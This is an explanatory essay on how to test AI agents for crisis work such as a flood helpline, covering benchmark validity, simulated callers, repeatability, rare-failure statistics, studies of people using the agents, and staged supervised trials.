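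Everything except the time limit has to stay the same. The water must rise at the same rate, the bridge must fail at the same moment, and the settlements must have the same needs. CREW-Wildfire already lets researchers recreate a landscape from a stored number, according to Ji and colleagues. The caller is harder to control because her second message depends on the agent's first reply, but the tester can still keep her personality, her knowledge and the model that plays her the same, then run each case many times. Yuan and colleagues similarly kept each simulated person and hurricane the same and changed only the message.

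The software around the agent also has to stay the same. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) reports that one model trained to analyse satellite images scored 8.44% with a minimal description of its tools and 45.26% with the full one. A difference that large could easily hide any trade-off between support and situational reasoning. The tester should also fix the maximum length of replies, since longer ones tend to earn more points on DistressBench. The rule for dividing supplies should be stated too, because without it, an agent that divides kits equally and one that divides them by need may be following different ideas of fairness equally well.

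A comparison with an agent that has all the facts would distinguish errors caused by poor decisions from those caused by missing information. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) includes such a baseline, in which one model receives all the information held by three separate agents and assigns ten tasks among them without negotiation. The paper gives an example in which even this baseline fails, so a joint test should also use ordinary code to calculate the best possible allocation.

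The three jobs also share information. Suppose the woman mentions that the pump in her sister's settlement has broken. This should increase the settlement's estimated need and so its share of the kits. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* separates three ways such a fact can get lost: the message format may have no room for it, the sender may leave it out, or the recipient may not use it. A tester could check whether the agent's notes have a place for the broken pump, whether the agent wrote it there, and whether the allocation changed. If the agent ended the call before the woman mentioned her sister, the test would show that cutting back on support had also made the allocation worse.

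## What a benchmark score can show about readiness for deployment

Suppose the agency builds a joint test of this kind and one agent scores 92 out of 100. The agency still has to decide whether to put that agent on the flood desk. A system is ready for deployment if, with its users and safeguards, it is fit for a stated job in a real crisis. A high score supports the conclusion that a system is ready only if five other things are true.

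| What has to be true | How it could fail at the flood desk |
|---|---|
| The test measures the ability | The support score partly rewards long replies, as on DistressBench |
| The cases resemble real ones | Simulated callers answer every question clearly |
| The result repeats | The agent's advice changes when the woman rephrases her question |
| Dangerous failures are rare enough | One caller in 100 hears that a closed bridge is open |
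| People do better with the agent | Callers misunderstand good advice, or staff ignore it |

### Whether the test measures the ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid. Emotional support and fairness are contested ideas too, so tests of crisis agents need this evidence at least as much.

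One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare how different tests rank the same models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. But benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A high BBQ score may therefore mainly reflect how well a model reasons.

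An agency could check its own support test in the same way. These are the ranks of five invented models.

| Model | Agency's support test | Another support test | Reasoning quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The agency's test has a correlation of 0.3 with the other support test and 0.9 with the quiz. Five models are too few to prove anything, but the same pattern across 50 would suggest that the test mostly measures general ability.

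A weak correlation between two support tests can also mean that each covers a different part of support, such as calming people or referring them to services. A strong correlation can be misleading because, as Desai and colleagues found, benchmarks with the same format sometimes agree more than benchmarks with the same subject. The agency should therefore choose a second test with a different marking method. All 56 benchmarks in the study used single exchanges, so it does not show how well tests of agents would do.

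### Whether the cases resemble real ones

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* sets out what a benchmark needs before a public body can rely on it. The tasks should be realistic, come from public-sector work, and depend on one another like steps in a real process. The benchmark should also report what the system costs to run and whether the system serves different groups equally well.

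The review began with 1,304 papers and kept 640. Of these, 518 tested agents, and 308 of those used realistic tasks. Only 94 of the 308 linked the tasks into a process, and eight of the 94 covered public-sector work, such as courts and logistics. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness.

A language model applied most of these labels, which did not always match the experts'. In a comparison on 54 papers, it identified a process much more often than they did (27.3% of papers against 8.8%). It identified public-sector relevance less often (15.2% against 23.5%), so *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The finding that no benchmark met every criterion probably still holds, because only one of the 518 papers reported both cost and fairness.

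Realistic tasks also need simulated people who behave realistically. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) simulated how residents of Philadelphia spent their time during a heatwave in July 2024. One version relied on general needs such as food and rest. The other added census data and daily routines from a national time-use survey. The researchers compared both with a household survey from the heatwave, which they had not used to build either version.

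| Comparison with real people | Without data on routines | With data on routines |
|---|---|---|
| Activities on a normal day (correlation) | 0.528 | 0.912 |
| Activities during the heatwave (correlation) | 0.349 | 0.836 |
| Size of the change between the two, as a share of the real change | 20.6% | 46.4% |

The extra data clearly helped. Without it, each simulated person's decisions made sense individually, but employed people hardly worked and spent much of the day on biological needs. However, the correlation of 0.836 makes the version with the data look more realistic than it is. People do much the same things on a hot day as on any other, so a simulation that copied their routines and ignored the heat could also score well. Reproducing the change in behaviour caused by heat is a harder test, and the version with the data produced less than half of that change.

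The real change is uncertain because it seems to come from comparing two different surveys, and it includes an increase in work or study, which is an odd response to a heatwave. But the result is still a warning for crisis tests, where the reaction to danger matters most. If simulated callers react too weakly to rising water, an agent will seem better at handling frightened people than it is.

Simulated people can be useful even when they forecast poorly. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months developing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners distrusted an early simulation of online misinformation because they had nothing to check it against. They came to trust a simulation of 13,000 people leaving a graduation ceremony after its exit time matched the roughly 20 minutes a real crowd had taken.

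Even the simulation's mistakes brought out information that the early interviews had missed. When the planners saw simulated students leaving without their relatives, they pointed out that families would look for one another. In a simulated storm, 80% of the crowd got out in 23% less time when one more exit was open, while moving the coordinators made little difference. The planners sent the extra exit for a feasibility review and made other changes to their procedures and training.

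Li and colleagues describe this as building trust on a routine event and then extending it to emergencies. That explains why the planners used the simulation, but it does not show that the simulation is accurate in an emergency. People leaving a graduation are not afraid, and the researchers never saw the procedures used in a real emergency. It is safer to use the simulation to look for gaps in a plan. In *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), five preparedness professionals changed exits, threats and announcements while a simulation was running and found weaknesses they had not noticed before. If planners can confirm a weakness themselves, it is worth fixing whether or not a real crowd would behave like the simulated one.

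### Whether the result repeats

A score can change when the tester uses different cases. If an agent passes 90 of 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so its true pass rate could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. Another agent that passes 86 may be just as good. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

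The agent may also behave differently on the same case from one try to the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on every try. They could solve every group when allowed several tries, so the lower score reflects inconsistency.

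The researchers chose questions that at least one model in a test panel had already got wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This matters for an agent that has to judge from a photograph whether water is running over a bridge.

Inconsistent answers can be dangerous when someone needs urgent help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK decided what to do in written medical scenarios, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

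*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents' reliability had lagged behind their accuracy and that many models were still sensitive to small changes in wording, so a better model is not necessarily a more reliable one. A tester could have the woman in the flood ask about "the bridge" in one run and "the crossing" in another, or mention her children first instead of last. None of these changes should affect whether the agent tells her to drive.

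### Rare but dangerous failures

Suppose the agent goes through 300 test calls without once telling a caller that a closed bridge is open. If its true failure rate is *p* and the calls are independent, its chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives it a 5% chance comes from solving

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* runs without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

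| Test calls without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in 50,000 real calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 5 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but the clean record cannot show that it is.

The calculation also assumes that the test calls are independent and resemble real ones. An agency could reach 300 calls by running 30 scenarios ten times each. If the agent tends to pass or fail all ten runs of a scenario together, the 300 calls provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit rises back to about 10%. The limit is even higher for uncommon callers. If only six of the 300 had hidden heart symptoms, like the father who fell on the stairs, six successes would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39% for people like him.

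A scoring method that misses failures weakens the evidence further. In Fadurudeen's test of weather assistants, automated text matching caught only 7% of the falsely reassuring replies. If a method with that detection rate found no failures in 300 calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Testers can find rare failures faster by deliberately choosing difficult callers, such as those who mumble, contradict themselves or insist that a closed bridge is open. Testers can use these tests to learn what goes wrong, but not how often it would go wrong in ordinary calls, because the callers are not a representative sample.

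### Whether people do better with the agent

Even reliable advice helps only if people understand it and act on it. In the UK study, Bean and colleagues tested three models in several ways and got very different results.

| Who worked on the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
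| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better at choosing what to do than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge, and worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the person's first message to the model left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often did not include it in their final answer.

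Tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems. The simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two groups named the right conditions in different scenarios. This is a serious problem for tests that use simulated callers, such as DispatchMAS.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. The participants also read about an illness they didn't have. A real patient might be more frightened but would know much more about the symptoms. The study gives little idea of how large the gap would be today, but it shows why an agency should measure it with real people.

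Professional users may not benefit much either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that compared clinicians who had help from a language model with clinicians who did not. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial found no safety problem.

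A simpler tool, a risk score that does not use a language model, did slightly better in Sweden. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) tested the score when several low-priority patients were waiting for the next ambulance. Dispatchers who saw the score sent the ambulance to the patient in the worst condition 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who did not. Random choice would have achieved 55.7%. The improvement was only just statistically significant, and the researchers warn that rerunning the estimates for missing data could move the result to either side of the significance threshold.

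The benefit also depends on whether staff follow the advice, which a benchmark that tested only the software would miss. The Swedish dispatchers chose the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores. By contrast, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested alerts for dispatchers in Copenhagen and found no benefit. Spangler and colleagues link this to staff not acting on the alerts.

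### What would happen without the agent

Supporters of crisis agents can reasonably argue that human responders make mistakes too. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, dispatchers miss up to 25% of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests during the first call. In a disaster, there may also be no person available to answer the phone, so an agent that makes mistakes could still save lives. In Sudan, some volunteers turned to chatbots when they could not reach experts.

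Whether an agent reduces harm depends on which calls it takes. In an invented example, 1,000 people call a flood helpline in one night and staff can answer only 600. Of these callers, 2% come to serious harm if a person answers, 5% if the agent answers and 10% if nobody does.

| Arrangement | Answered by staff | Answered by the agent | Unanswered | People seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 600 | 0 | 400 | 52 |
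| Agent takes only the overflow | 600 | 400 | 0 | 32 |
| Agent replaces the staff | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

If an agency replaced its staff with the agent, fewer people would come to harm than before. But keeping the staff and giving the agent only the overflow would prevent 18 more cases of serious harm than replacing them.

Researchers could test whether a real agent helps by randomly assigning overflow callers either to speak to the agent immediately or to wait for a person, as they do now. People who did not know which callers had spoken to the agent would compare outcomes for all callers in the two groups, including those who hung up.

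The researchers should also look at how errors cluster, because two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks in a disaster. A dispatcher who wrongly believes a bridge is open can mislead only one caller at a time, and colleagues may know better. If every copy of an agent relies on the same outdated entry about the bridge, the agent could mislead hundreds of callers at once.

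### How results age

A score applies only to the version tested, and even a small update can change it. On DistressBench, Claude Fable 5.1 returned far fewer empty replies than Fable 5. That update was an improvement, but another could make an agent worse. If an agency had run 30,000 test calls without a failure before an update, the result would put an upper limit on only the old version's failure rate.

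Careful studies with people often take so long that the models they test are outdated by publication. The UK researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published them in February 2026. Their results on three old models are weak evidence about whether today's models would fail in the same way. Higher scores on medical exams did not predict better results for people in the study, so better exam scores alone would not show that the problem has gone away.

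Conditions can also change after testing, even if the model stays the same. Spangler and colleagues recruited patients for almost four years and monitored whether the risk score still matched how ill patients turned out to be. They retrained it once after seeing possible signs of decline and again when a second dispatch centre joined. They needed this monitoring to find that accuracy was not steadily declining. A flood agent would need similar checks whenever its maps, shelter lists or dispatch rules changed.

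Benchmarks are well suited to comparing two versions because the agency can give both the same cases. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 200 cases and the new one fails 14. The new version may have fixed 14 of the old failures and introduced eight new ones. Staff should read those eight before installing the update. If one of them sends a caller onto the flooded bridge, the lower total does not justify installing the update.

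Ruling a system out also takes much less benchmark evidence than approving one. An agent that sends a calm, cooperative caller onto a closed bridge has shown that it can make that mistake, and a real flood would probably be harder than the test. The GPT-4o teams in CREW-Wildfire that did worse than doing nothing were unfit to fight a real fire. Before rejecting a system, the agency should check that the test is sound, since a wrong answer key or a formatting problem can make a good system look bad.

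### From benchmark to supervised trial

An agency can collect stronger evidence in stages, giving the agent more influence only after it has performed well with less influence. For the flood desk, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the agency learns | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Handles simulated cases | Which mistakes it makes | It sends a caller onto a closed bridge |
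| Exercise | Works with real responders and people acting as callers | Whether people understand it and correct its errors | Staff accept wrong advice they had time to check |
| Silent run | Analyses real calls without showing anyone its advice | Whether its advice would have been right | It misses urgent cases that staff recognised |
| Supervised trial | Advises staff on randomly chosen calls | Whether callers do better | More callers come to harm when staff have its advice |

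The Swedish ambulance study took similar steps. The researchers first tested their risk score on past patients' records, then used a pilot study to plan the trial. The trial included only patients whom a nurse had already judged low priority. Dispatchers excluded cases in which another factor should take precedence, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold, and could overrule the score after talking to the nurses. A committee monitored patient safety. The software also calculated scores for the comparison group but did not display them, so the researchers could see what it would have recommended.

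The early stages predicted the later result quite well. Based on the pilot and a simulation, Spangler and colleagues expected the score to raise correct choices by 5 percentage points, from 65.3% to 70.3%. In the trial, the improvement was 5.8 points. This is encouraging for staged testing, although the tool did one narrow job and ambulance crews could measure whether it had chosen correctly. An agent that talks to callers, judges road conditions and divides supplies could go wrong in many more ways, so its early results may predict later ones less well.

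A trial also has to deal with consent, since there is no time to get it from a caller whose house is flooding. In Sweden, an ethics board let the researchers include patients without asking them first. The researchers wrote to the patients afterwards and removed 250 ambulance decisions from the study because someone involved had declined to take part.

Even a successful trial would probably take place on ordinary busy nights, when the phones work and most roads are open. In the first real flood, the agency could limit the agent to the kinds of calls it handled in the trial and keep enough staff available to take over. The agency should also record the information the agent had at each step, so that staff could turn the calls that went badly into new test cases before the next flood.
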